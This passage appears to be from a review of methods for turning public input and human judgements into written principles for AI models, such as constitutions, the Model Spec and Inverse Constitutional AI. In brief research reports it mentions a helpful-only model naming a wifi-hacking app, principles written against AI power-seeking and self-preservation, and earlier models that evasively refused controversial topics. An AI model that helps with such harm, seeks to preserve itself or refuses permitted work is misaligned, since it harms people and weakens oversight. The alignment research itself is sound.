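Participants mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues calculated each statement's polarisation index as 1 minus the gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing. The index runs from 0 for a unanimous statement to 1 for an even split. The median was 0.25, which a statement would score if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed.

The votes support the claim that participants agreed on general statements about chatbots, which is narrower than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. Prothro and Grigg's voters also agreed almost unanimously on general statements about democracy, but disagreed when interviewers asked who should be allowed to speak or run for mayor. A habit of agreeing with statements could also have raised the figures, and the index can't distinguish it from conviction.

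About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, though the researchers judged the overlap by hand and some matches were borderline. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, such as being friendly, whereas Anthropic's focused more on avoiding harm. Anthropic had drawn on documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Participants seem mostly to have written their principles from scratch, though one submitted Asimov's law about not letting humans come to harm.

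The public's constitution contained no instructions for resolving conflicts between its principles. For example, the model was supposed to choose the most friendly response and also the most "unbiased and objective" one. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and say that, in practice, resolving them would need much more human input.

### The model trained on the public's principles

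To test whether the public's list made a difference, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, using the same training data, settings and random seeds. The two models were hard to tell apart on most tests.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions, correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
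| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from paid raters who talked to two models at once and picked the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons per pair of models. The 22-point gap is small and only just statistically significant. It means the higher-scoring model would win about 53 comparisons in 100. Which model the gap favours is unclear, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text.

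The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people did something, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. This is consistent with the public's interest in accessibility, but comparing one pair of models can't show which principle was responsible.

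Another test compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The public's model matched every group slightly less well, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. Participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model won't necessarily answer a poll the way they would, so the exercise would look like a failure if judged by how closely the model's opinions resembled the public's.

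The same model was more willing to answer a question with a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues see both behaviours as consistent with objectivity. They may be right, but someone who voted for an unbiased AI could also have wanted it to set out both sides of a political question instead of declining to answer. The vote didn't settle which approach people wanted, so the model's behaviour depended on how it interpreted the principle.

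The researchers also picked some prompts to bring out differences between the two lists, so these examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they did not report asking the participants whether the finished model behaved as they had hoped.

### Ranking responses to contested prompts

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, judged responses to prompts without having to read the Model Spec. The researchers wrote prompts on which people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with four responses, three of which a model had generated to reflect different opinions about how to answer. For each of five to 20 prompts, participants ranked the four responses, explained their ranking and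 scored a list of criteria. They had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their own language.

To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same responses by the Spec's principles. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

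How impressive 80% agreement is depends on how different the responses were. Four responses make six pairs. If one response is plainly bad, people and the model will both rank it last, which settles three of the six pairs. They could then agree on only 60% of the remaining pairs and still reach 80% overall. OpenAI's responses reflected different opinions, so this may not have happened often, but we can't tell from the average alone.

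The comparison measures the model as well as the Spec. Readers could apply the same line of the Spec differently, and OpenAI gives the example of the line telling models to generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". Earlier training on human preferences had probably also influenced how GPT-5 Thinking read the Spec, and the model might have agreed with participants fairly often without it. Having the same model rank the responses with and without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the principles.

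### What OpenAI changed and declined

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and explanations, drafted changes, and used a model to check whether participants' explanations supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that people would value a response that recognized an indirect sign of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read every response and explanation once the number of participants grows.

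Proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the work, gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new version states that this covers content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. OpenAI counted such changes as clarifications because participants wanted something the existing principles arguably already allowed.

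OpenAI did not act on two other preferences, according to OwnYourAI. Many participants favoured letting the model tailor political content more closely to particular audiences, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

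The political case shows why a company might reasonably refuse to turn a popular response into a rule. A participant who likes a campaign message written for young farmers is judging only that message, but a rule permitting such messages would also let someone request a million of them, each for a different voter. OpenAI makes this point about its own study, which asked about individual prompts and didn't ask people to consider wider effects or weigh principles against each other. OpenAI could have described the risk of mass targeting and asked participants about the rule directly, but it didn't check its final proposals with them.

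OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and decided which results to accept, and changes to the most authoritative parts of the Spec were the least likely to pass. In Coyne's terms, participants gave evidence about what people prefer, but OpenAI kept the authority. The same is largely true of Anthropic's exercise, although the votes there directly determined which statements went into the constitution.

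The work affected the published document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025 credit public input with several improvements to the Model Spec, including to the sections "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together". The notes don't list the changes individually, so an outsider can't easily trace a participant's ranking to a particular sentence.

### Criteria that participants wrote for one prompt

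Along with rankings, which don't show participants' reasons, OpenAI had collected criteria for judging responses. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released them in *CoVal*, a dataset of around 15,000 criteria covering 986 prompts. After ranking four responses to a prompt, each participant rated six criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. These rubric items are more specific than most principles but more general than a choice between two responses.

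Some of the criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive average ratings both to a criterion that the model should stick to those advantages and leave out moral commentary, and to one that it should discuss patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. The full dataset keeps such conflicts, while a shorter version keeps about four highly rated criteria per prompt that a single response should be able to meet. For this prompt, the shorter version includes a criterion to mention the effects on gender equality and drops the one to stick to the economics, so it doesn't show that participants supported that approach too.

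To check whether the criteria reflect what people want, the researchers used them to score new responses. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 12, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 6 contributes 6. Popular criteria therefore count for more, but 16 people don't count 16 times as much as one.

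The researchers tested these scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers. For each prompt, people ranked three responses: the original favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten the same number of times only to be clearer and more helpful. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for both the newcomers and the people who had helped write the criteria.

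The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, getting about three-quarters of the pairs right. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each person, so a list of shared criteria can predict the average more easily than it can predict one woman's choice. The full and shorter versions performed almost equally well. When two responses had similar scores, however, predictions based on them were only slightly better than guessing.

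Length could explain some of this success. Meeting more criteria usually takes more words, and people often prefer longer responses for other reasons. Giving the other rewrite the same number of revisions makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee equal length. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained to raise its score might produce long answers that address each criterion only superficially.

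The shorter lists can also contain tensions the researchers meant to remove. In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The table paraphrases the four criteria and shows which of them two versions of GPT-5 met.

| Criterion | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage the parent to express unconditional love | No | Yes |
| Stay neutral and avoid personal opinions | Yes | Yes |
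| Affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as others | Yes | Yes |
| Offer at least three conversation starters and a short script | No | Yes |

It is hard to see how a response could stay neutral and also affirm the moral legitimacy of same-sex relationships, which some parents reject. GPT-5 Chat received credit for both, although its reply left blanks for the parent to fill in with the family's beliefs. A strict reader might have credited it only for neutrality.

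The criteria let people test objections to the result in a way that a ranking alone would not. Hitzig and colleagues point out that if some people think a model shouldn't encourage unconditional love as a norm, an analyst can remove the criterion that rewards this and see whether GPT-5 Thinking still comes out ahead. Based on the table, it would, because it also met the criterion about conversation starters.

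### Values within a situation

An exercise can describe a concrete situation without asking people to judge a particular reply. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) divides alignment with human values into three tasks: eliciting values from people, reconciling them into something a model can be trained on, and training the model. The paper focuses on the first two.

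In the Meaning Alignment Institute's first trial, which OpenAI funded, 500 people sampled to represent the US population considered divisive situations, such as a user asking a chatbot for advice about abortion. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute's own account of the trial, the process collects participants' moral intuitions about such situations and compiles the "wisest" of them into a structure called a moral graph.

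A vote on "respect users' autonomy" applies equally to a user choosing a font and a user considering an abortion. Participants who are asked about each situation separately can prioritize autonomy in one and something else in the other. They don't see a reply, so its length or tone can't sway them, but they have to imagine it, as people voting on principles do.

Looking for the wisest intuitions also differs from looking for the most popular ones, because a value that few people mention at first could become prominent if others recognise it as wiser than their own. The Meaning Alignment Institute says the process had "bridging effects" on its divisive topics. If people on both sides of the abortion debate can agree on how to treat a frightened user, that would be what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. But a developer would still need to know whether participants agreed on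 actual replies or only on the name of a value.

### Revising policies against cases

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a website where a community can work on a policy and a set of cases together. The policies are rules about what a group allows or forbids, such as those for a university class, and are not specifically about the behaviour of an AI. Members discuss and vote on whether each case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy. They then use the cases to criticise the policy, revise it or propose a new one.

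Suppose a class has the policy "Students may use AI to edit their essays." Somebody adds the case of a student who writes a rough draft and has a chatbot rewrite every sentence. The policy seems to allow this, but most of the class votes to forbid it. Because members vote without regard to the policy, the class can see the mismatch and discuss it. They might change the policy to allow AI to correct grammar but not to rewrite. Or they might decide that the student did nothing wrong, keep the policy and change their votes.

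Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's exercise gave participants that opportunity. Anthropic's participants didn't see their principles applied to a response before voting, so they couldn't find out whether a principle had consequences they disliked. OpenAI's participants wrote criteria after seeing responses, but they didn't approve or revise the general rules the company drafted from their answers.

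Other projects also link rules to cases. In case law grounding, someone deciding a new case consults past decisions on similar cases instead of relying only on written guidelines. STELA, a Google DeepMind project, developed rules for chatbots through discussions with communities that AI developers rarely consult.

People may also change their criteria by looking at outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed this when people graded a model's responses, and called it criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. For example, a grader might start with the criterion "the reply is concise", then see a concise reply that leaves out a necessary warning and decide that completeness matters more.

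Criteria drift is a practical problem because a grader who changes her standard partway through has judged the early and later responses differently. Averaging the two sets of grades would treat a considered change of mind as inconsistency. She could regrade the early responses, but that takes time and may lead to further changes. Drift also casts doubt on principles that people endorsed before seeing any output, since they might have worded them differently after seeing some. The later wording isn't necessarily better, because if the responses share one annoying feature, a grader may overreact to it and write a criterion that works badly for everything else.

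### Political neutrality in two formats

Participants in the two companies' exercises seem to disagree about how AI should handle politics. Anthropic's participants voted for an AI that is as unbiased and objective as possible on any topic, while many of OpenAI's participants wanted a model to produce more tailored political content than the Model Spec allowed. This difference does not by itself prove that people endorse neutrality in principle but abandon it in practice.

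The details don't support that conclusion. When a prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants in the response study on average rated presenting arguments on both sides positively and taking a clear, one-sided stance negatively. So when the user asked for information, they wanted roughly what Anthropic's participants had voted for. A request to write a campaign message is different, because the user supplies the opinion and the model helps express it. Someone can consistently want an AI to stay neutral when asked what it thinks and still help when asked to draft a speech.

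All of Anthropic's participants were also American, compared with about a third of OpenAI's, and Americans may have particular reasons to worry about political bias. An experiment that randomly assigned people from one population to the two formats, and included both kinds of request in each, would separate these explanations.

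## Deriving written principles from judgements on responses

OpenAI had a model read people's rankings of responses and draft new wording for the Model Spec. Other researchers have developed that step into a general method, which turns a set of choices between responses into a short list of principles that would lead to the same choices. Developers can read the list to see what the feedback seems to reward before training a model on it. Deleting an unwanted principle from the list is also much easier than removing it from a reward model.

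### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional training, a model starts with principles and uses them to choose between responses. Inverse Constitutional AI works in the opposite direction. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, define the task as finding the list c, with no more than n principles, that maximises

agreement(people's choices, a model's choices when it follows c)

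Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. Nobody can test every possible list, so the researchers use an algorithm with five steps:

1. A language model reads two responses and a person's choice between them, then proposes several principles that could explain the choice. For the woman who picked the gentle reply to the novelist, it might propose "select the kinder response", "select the response that suggests a next step" and "select the longer response".
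2. Software converts each proposal into a vector, a row of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each cluster and discards the rest as near-duplicates.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and says which response it favours, or that the principle isn't relevant. The algorithm compares these verdicts with people's choices.
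5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

The ranking subtracts a principle's incorrect verdicts from its correct ones, so it rewards wide application as well as accuracy. A principle with 300 correct verdicts and 150 incorrect ones scores 150, while one with 120 correct and 10 incorrect scores 110. The last two steps contribute most to accuracy, which fell on every dataset the researchers tried when they left those steps out.

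Models trained on human feedback can already predict which response most people prefer, so a list of principles can seem to explain people's choices when it doesn't. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every majority choice in AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each of 648 pairs of responses. Without a list, the model matched only 27% of the reversed choices, so it must have matched about 73% of the real ones. With a list it had derived from 65 reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the choices in 65 new reversed pairs. When 324 pairs were used to derive the list and another 324 to test it, the list raised the match rate from 34% to 61%.

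The lists therefore contain information about the choices, at least when GPT-4o applies them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same reversed lists. On the real choices, GPT-4o's list slightly reduced agreement, so its only value there was that people could read it.

Findeis and colleagues also derived a personal list of principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Each list improved predictions for its own user but worked poorly for the other. However, these users had made only nine and twelve choices, and the researchers tested the lists on the same choices used to derive them, so three principles could fit nine choices partly by luck.

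### Different lists that fit the same choices

Principles that reproduce a person's choices aren't necessarily the ones the person followed. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle that favours the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to nearly all the choices in PRISM and correctly predicted 57.7% of those. Hardly anyone would vote for such a principle. Participants may have wanted detail or mistaken length for thoroughness, and either would have led to many of the same choices.

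The principle is still worth knowing about, because a reward model could learn it from the data even if nobody intended it. But if a bias is missing from the list, a developer can't conclude that the dataset is free of it, because the algorithm may have picked other principles that fit equally well.

Two lists of principles can fit people's choices equally well and have almost nothing in common. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had two models derive lists from PRISM. On new pairs, DeepSeek v3.1's list reproduced 65.7% of people's choices and GPT-4o mini's reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favoured responses that showed understanding of the user's concern or paid attention to relationships. GPT-4o mini's favoured responses that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice about managing cash flow. The example shows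 that accuracy can't settle which list describes what people wanted, but it doesn't show how often lists differ this much, because Clifford and colleagues picked it for its matching accuracies.

A list of principles derived from people's judgements can't include a principle if the responses they judged never differed in the relevant way. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the preferences a dataset could reveal from those its annotators expressed. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a text's vector down into a few features people can interpret. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same kind of network to six datasets and finds that five to ten concepts, such as using headers and several paragraphs, account for much of what predicts people's choices. This is consistent with a short list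 of principles, though many of the concepts may be about style.

### Adding reasons and general values

Bell and colleagues designed Grounded Constitutional AI to address both problems by adding annotators' written reasons and the general statements that PRISM participants wrote before using a model. They call principles derived from the reasons "contextual" and those derived from the statements "general". The method has four steps, most of which treat the two sources differently.

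The first step produces candidate principles. For contextual principles, a model rewrites each annotator's reasons from HelpSteer2 as a principle that could apply to other prompts. For example, one annotator preferred a response because it explained how it would approach a topic, and the model turned this into advice to give a clear, detailed plan. For general principles, a model splits each PRISM participant's statement into separate ideas, which can lose information. In the paper's example, a participant ended with "Always be respectful", but the model extracted three principles, none of which mentions respect.

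The second step groups similar candidates. For general principles, Bell and colleagues use proportionally fair clustering, which is meant to keep a group of participants with similar values from being absorbed into a larger one. They don't recommend it for contextual principles. An annotator whose prompts were all about cooking would produce many principles about recipes, and representing them proportionally would reflect the choice of prompts rather than what the annotator cares about.

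In the third step, a model summarises the five candidates nearest the centre of each cluster, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI picks one at random. The fourth step scores the summaries. A contextual principle's score depends on how well it predicts annotators' choices:

score = correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on all six of its relevant pairs scores 6/15, or 0.40, while one that is right on 350 of 500 scores 350/509, or 0.69.

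General principles can't be scored this way, because the PRISM statements don't come with choices between responses. Bell and colleagues could have tested them on the HelpSteer2 choices, but that would have defeated the purpose of including them. A principle against dangerous advice would score badly because it is irrelevant to most of those pairs, and the researchers wanted a second source to cover what those pairs leave out.

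Bell and colleagues instead rank the clusters of general principles by how close together the vectors in each cluster are, as a rough substitute for consensus. This measures similar wording more than agreement. A cluster of three nearly identical sentences would rank above one in which hundreds of people described a shared worry in different ways. They concede that their scores are far removed from human input and that nobody has approved the resulting principles, which they regard as candidates for people to discuss and ratify.

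### Two surveys with different answers

The final list combined five principles from each source. For comparison, the researchers ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the HelpSteer2 choices alone. The combined list includes principles about being factual, friendly and impartial, avoiding false or harmful information, and adopting the style a user asks for. The choices-only list is almost entirely about explaining things well. One of its principles is to give "a detailed, well-explained answer" and another is to give "detailed informative content about the topic".

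The researchers recruited 101 people in the United States and showed both lists to 51 of them. The table shows how many favoured each list.

| What participants compared | Combined list | Choices-only list | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which they personally preferred | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which they preferred for governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence, meaning no contradictions | 25 | 9 | 16 |
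| Consensus, meaning acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

About 80% preferred the combined list, both personally and for governing AI. Bell and colleagues also report that it won 74% of the time on coherence and 71% on consensus, but these figures leave out people who favoured neither list. Among everyone who answered, only about half chose it on each measure.

Participants most often cited factual accuracy to explain their preference. Bell and colleagues report that all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the combined list, but their table of themes contains only 48 such mentions. In half of the 20 answers that favoured the choices-only list, participants said it would make a model more direct.

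The other 50 participants each rated six principles one at a time, three from each list, without seeing either list as a whole. On a five-point scale, their personal agreement averaged 4.44 for principles from the combined list and 4.57 for principles from the choices-only list. Their agreement that the principles were suitable for governing AI averaged 4.39 and 4.44, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

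The choices-only principles scored slightly higher on all nine questions, including moral grounding, on which the first group had favoured the combined list by 43 to 2. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. The paper reports a significant difference on only one of seven qualities, but its figures show two, fairness and resistance to distortion, both favouring the choices-only principles.

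These ratings show the ceiling effect found in other surveys of AI principles, but a finer scale wouldn't necessarily have helped. There is little wrong with a principle that calls for a detailed, well-explained answer. The choices-only list is weak because several of its principles call for much the same thing and none mentions false or harmful information. People couldn't notice that while reading one principle at a time. Similarly, factual accuracy was the most common reason for preferring the combined list, but the principle about offering factual and accurate information ranked only tenth of 20 when people rated principles singly.

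A developer who asks people to approve principles one by one can end up with a list that nobody would have chosen as a whole. Anthropic's public exercise had this weakness, since participants voted on separate statements and never judged the finished constitution. Developers can still use ratings of individual principles to identify those that people reject, but they also need to show people complete lists and ask what is missing.

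Bell and colleagues conclude that constitutions are more than the sum of their parts. The surveys don't quite establish this, because the first group compared two complete lists side by side, while the second group rated each principle without an alternative. Having to choose may have produced some of the difference. A third group that rated one complete list without seeing the other would help separate the two explanations.

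The surveys also can't show whether the annotators' reasons improved the list, because the combined list used both the reasons and the PRISM statements, while the choices-only list used neither. Since so many participants mentioned accuracy, safety and fairness, the general PRISM statements may have caused most of the difference between the lists. Comparing the choices-only list with one that added only the reasons would test this.

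### Models trained on the two lists

To see whether the lists lead to different behaviour, the researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, one with each list. A model criticised and revised answers to 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful output, using a principle drawn at random from the list. GPT-4.1 mini then used the same list to choose one answer from each of about 4,000 pairs. They trained each copy on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model.

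The two models did about equally well on standard tests. The combined list's model correctly answered 62.4% of general-knowledge questions and 42.3% of questions about social bias, and the other model correctly answered 62.1% and 42.7%.

They differed much more on 100 red-team prompts, which testers write to provoke harmful responses. The researchers read the responses and labelled what each one did.

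| What the response did | Model trained on the combined list | Model trained on the choices-only list |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced the harm or redirected the user | 75% | 37% |
| Offered harmless resources or advice | 66% | 39% |
| Made harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Spread misinformation | 0% | 7% |
| Discriminated against people | 0% | 6% |

The gap is expected given the lists. When GPT-4.1 mini compared two answers to a dangerous request, the choices-only list had no principle about harm for it to apply, and several of the list's principles favoured the more detailed answer. Concern about harm was missing from ordinary choices, so it was also weaker in the trained model. The standard tests couldn't detect this because they measure knowledge and stereotyping.

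The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers assigned the labels themselves and some are debatable. For example, they labelled one response from the choices-only model as both misinformation and a harmful or violent suggestion. The user had asked for a fake news article about Samsung, but the response mostly tells readers that a rumour about a waterproof phone is false.

### Wording that matches choices and wording that models follow

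A developer also has to decide how to phrase a principle. For *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles from sources including Anthropic's constitution, public contributions and psychological theories of values. They had Llama-3-8B, another small model, use each principle to choose between responses in 1,800 conversations that people had judged. On average, its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time.

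Principles that describe what a response should do matched people's choices more often than principles that describe what it should avoid, with an odds ratio of 1.27. If negative principles matched 55% of choices, for example, positive ones would match about 61%, which is a smaller increase than the 27% the paper infers from the odds ratio. Principles about traits, such as being reliable, did slightly worse than principles about actions (an odds ratio of 0.95, or a difference of about one percentage point).

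Wording may not be the cause, because the positive and negative principles also covered different subjects. Principles against giving financial advice and for caution about medical advice were among the worst performers, matching about 51% of choices. Few conversations involve either subject, and the model had to pick a response even when the principle was irrelevant, so a result near chance is unsurprising. A fairer test would compare two wordings of the same idea, such as the honesty pair that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests.

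Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained one model on 58 of Anthropic's principles and another on 15 that a statistical method had selected as stable and not redundant. For each of the 58 principles, Llama-3-8B judged whether a trained model or the original had given the better response to each of 300 prompts.

The pattern reversed. Eight of the ten principles on which the 58-principle model did best were negative, while eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. It won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but 26% on being friendly. Across all the principles, it won 45.5%, so by this measure training on the constitution made the model slightly worse at following it.

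The researchers suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than broad ideals. Another possible explanation is that all the training data came from conversations about harmlessness, which could make a model more cautious, and a cautious reply is likely to seem less aggressive but also less friendly. The pattern also had exceptions, since the lowest-scoring principle was a negative one. The results show that a developer can't assume that a principle which matches people's choices well will also change a model as intended, but they don't justify rewriting every principle as a prohibition.

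The model trained on the shorter list of 15 principles resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards 67.9% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on 58 principles and 44.7% for the original model. It did about as well as the 58-principle model on resisting misuse, general knowledge and mathematics, so many of the 58 principles were probably redundant.

### One list applied in different ways

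A list of principles usually contains no weights, so which reply it favours can depend on how someone applies it. If "be honest" and "be specific" favour the blunt reply to the novelist and "be kind" favours the gentle one, a majority vote of the principles picks the blunt reply, but a model that reads all three might give kindness more weight and pick the gentle one.

Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters, using three datasets and six models to derive lists of 30 principles. They applied each list in several ways to pairs of responses that hadn't contributed to it. A language model that read the whole list reproduced 64.5% of people's choices, a majority vote of the principles reproduced 60.7%, and always following the most accurate principle that applied reproduced 60.1%. The first two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs.

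The language model may have done better because it also used what it had already learned about people's preferences. In the larger test by Findeis and colleagues, the model must have matched about 66% of the original choices without a list. When a model using a list matches about the same share, much of that agreement may come from the model rather than the list.

A decision tree would make the rule for combining principles explicit, as a series of questions that anyone could follow, but the trees reproduced only 58.0% of choices. Clifford and colleagues point out that, with an odd number d of principles, a tree that exactly copies a majority vote needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints. For 29 principles that is 16,384, which would make the tree too large to read. A small tree has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest, so it copies a system of priorities better than a system that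 weighs many considerations.

Models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair of responses, they chose the same response only 72.2% of the time. When one model judged the same principles twice, it made the same choice 80.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency, but some comes from interpreting the principle differently.

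Part of the problem is that the original algorithm often proposed poor principles. Some were too narrow to be useful, such as preferring a response with more specific hashtags, and others were too vague to decide many comparisons. Clifford and colleagues developed a version, ICAI+, that tests candidate principles on a small sample and discards the worst. It then shows a model where the borderline ones succeed and fail, and has it rewrite them. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as giving specific details unless the user wants a brief answer.

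With these principles, the readable method, a majority vote, nearly caught up with a language model, reproducing 64.6% of people's choices compared with the model's 65.5%. The two methods also agreed with each other more often, on 78.4% of pairs. But agreement between different models about which response a principle favoured hardly changed, at 73.0%, and they agreed slightly less often than before about whether a principle applied. A weaker model may be more likely to misread longer principles with exceptions.

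The individual principles improved more than the final predictions, whose accuracy rose by only about one percentage point when a language model applied the list. A principle's accuracy and the share of pairs it covers are therefore poor guides to how much it will add to a list, since an accurate principle adds little if another already makes the same predictions. Clifford and colleagues suggest looking instead for pairs whose verdict changes when a different model or rule applies the list. People could then examine those pairs and revise the principles before a developer trains on them.

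## Training a model on principles and response ratings together

Developers who have both a list of principles and a set of response ratings can train a model on both. They can use principles for some subjects and ratings for others, or turn a principle into a question that someone answers about each response. They could also treat what a person says about principles and which responses she chooses as evidence of the same priorities.

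### Principles for harm, ratings for helpfulness

In Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic used human ratings to train a model to be helpful and written principles to train it to avoid harm.

The method starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only on human ratings of helpfulness, so it will help with almost anything. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it names an app. The researchers then have the model criticise its reply using a randomly drawn principle, then rewrite the reply. The new reply advises against hacking because that would invade the neighbour's privacy. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each harmful prompt, they fine-tune a fresh model on the rewritten replies, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

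Bai and colleagues next use reinforcement learning, with one reward model trained on both the AI feedback on harm and the human ratings of helpfulness. The model gives each response a single score, even when being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. The balance between the two probably depends in part on how many comparisons of each kind were in the training data.

Anthropic replaced the human ratings of harm partly because crowdworkers in its earlier work had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so the model often refused to discuss controversial subjects. The constitutional model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human ratings of harm.

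However, the test's instructions favoured the constitutional model. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the test to prefer a reply that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. It had asked the earlier raters only which reply was more harmless. Ratings collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

Principles were also easier to correct than ratings. When trained too much, the model scolded people or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. To make the same correction through human ratings, they would have had to collect new ones.

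### One broad principle or many narrow ones

Using more of the 16 principles did not make the rewritten replies noticeably less harmful. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested whether a single broad principle would be enough.

The researchers chose five traits that an AI might express, including a desire for power and a desire for self-preservation, and wrote four principles against each. As an alternative, they wrote nine versions of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. In one version, the question is which response someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer. A model labelled the same pairs of responses under each set of principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels.

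The narrow principles worked somewhat better on the traits they named. The broad principle did nearly as well on several traits but poorly when an AI insisted on its right to define its own identity. In those cases it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. On ordinary harmful replies, a reward model built from the broad principle and a wider range of prompts did better than one fitted to human ratings of helpfulness and harm.

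The broad principle worked only with the largest model Kundu and colleagues tried, which had 175 billion parameters. The principle relies on the model's understanding of what is good for humanity. They call this a potentially huge problem, because that understanding comes from the training data and may vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that developers may find the resulting bias hard to detect before release. For example, a model trained on the broad principle would not say whether it believed in welcoming immigrants, on the grounds that such questions are a matter for people. None of the nine wordings mentions political neutrality, so someone who had voted for "do what's best for humanity" could hardly have predicted this refusal.

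A set of principles can include both broad and narrow ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues cut 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15, keeping broad ones about putting humanity first as well as four about cultural sensitivity.

Both Anthropic experiments used models that are now several generations old. Later methods have mostly replaced "which response is less harmful?" with narrower questions.

### Rules as questions about a response

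In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used 23 rules to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers factual questions. The rules are easy to turn into yes-or-no questions about a reply. For example, "Do not offer financial advice" becomes "Did this reply offer financial advice?"

People judged Sparrow in two ways. In one task, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it and then said whether they had succeeded. The researchers fitted one reward model to the choices and another to the verdicts on rules. They then trained Sparrow on

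reward = preference score + average rule score

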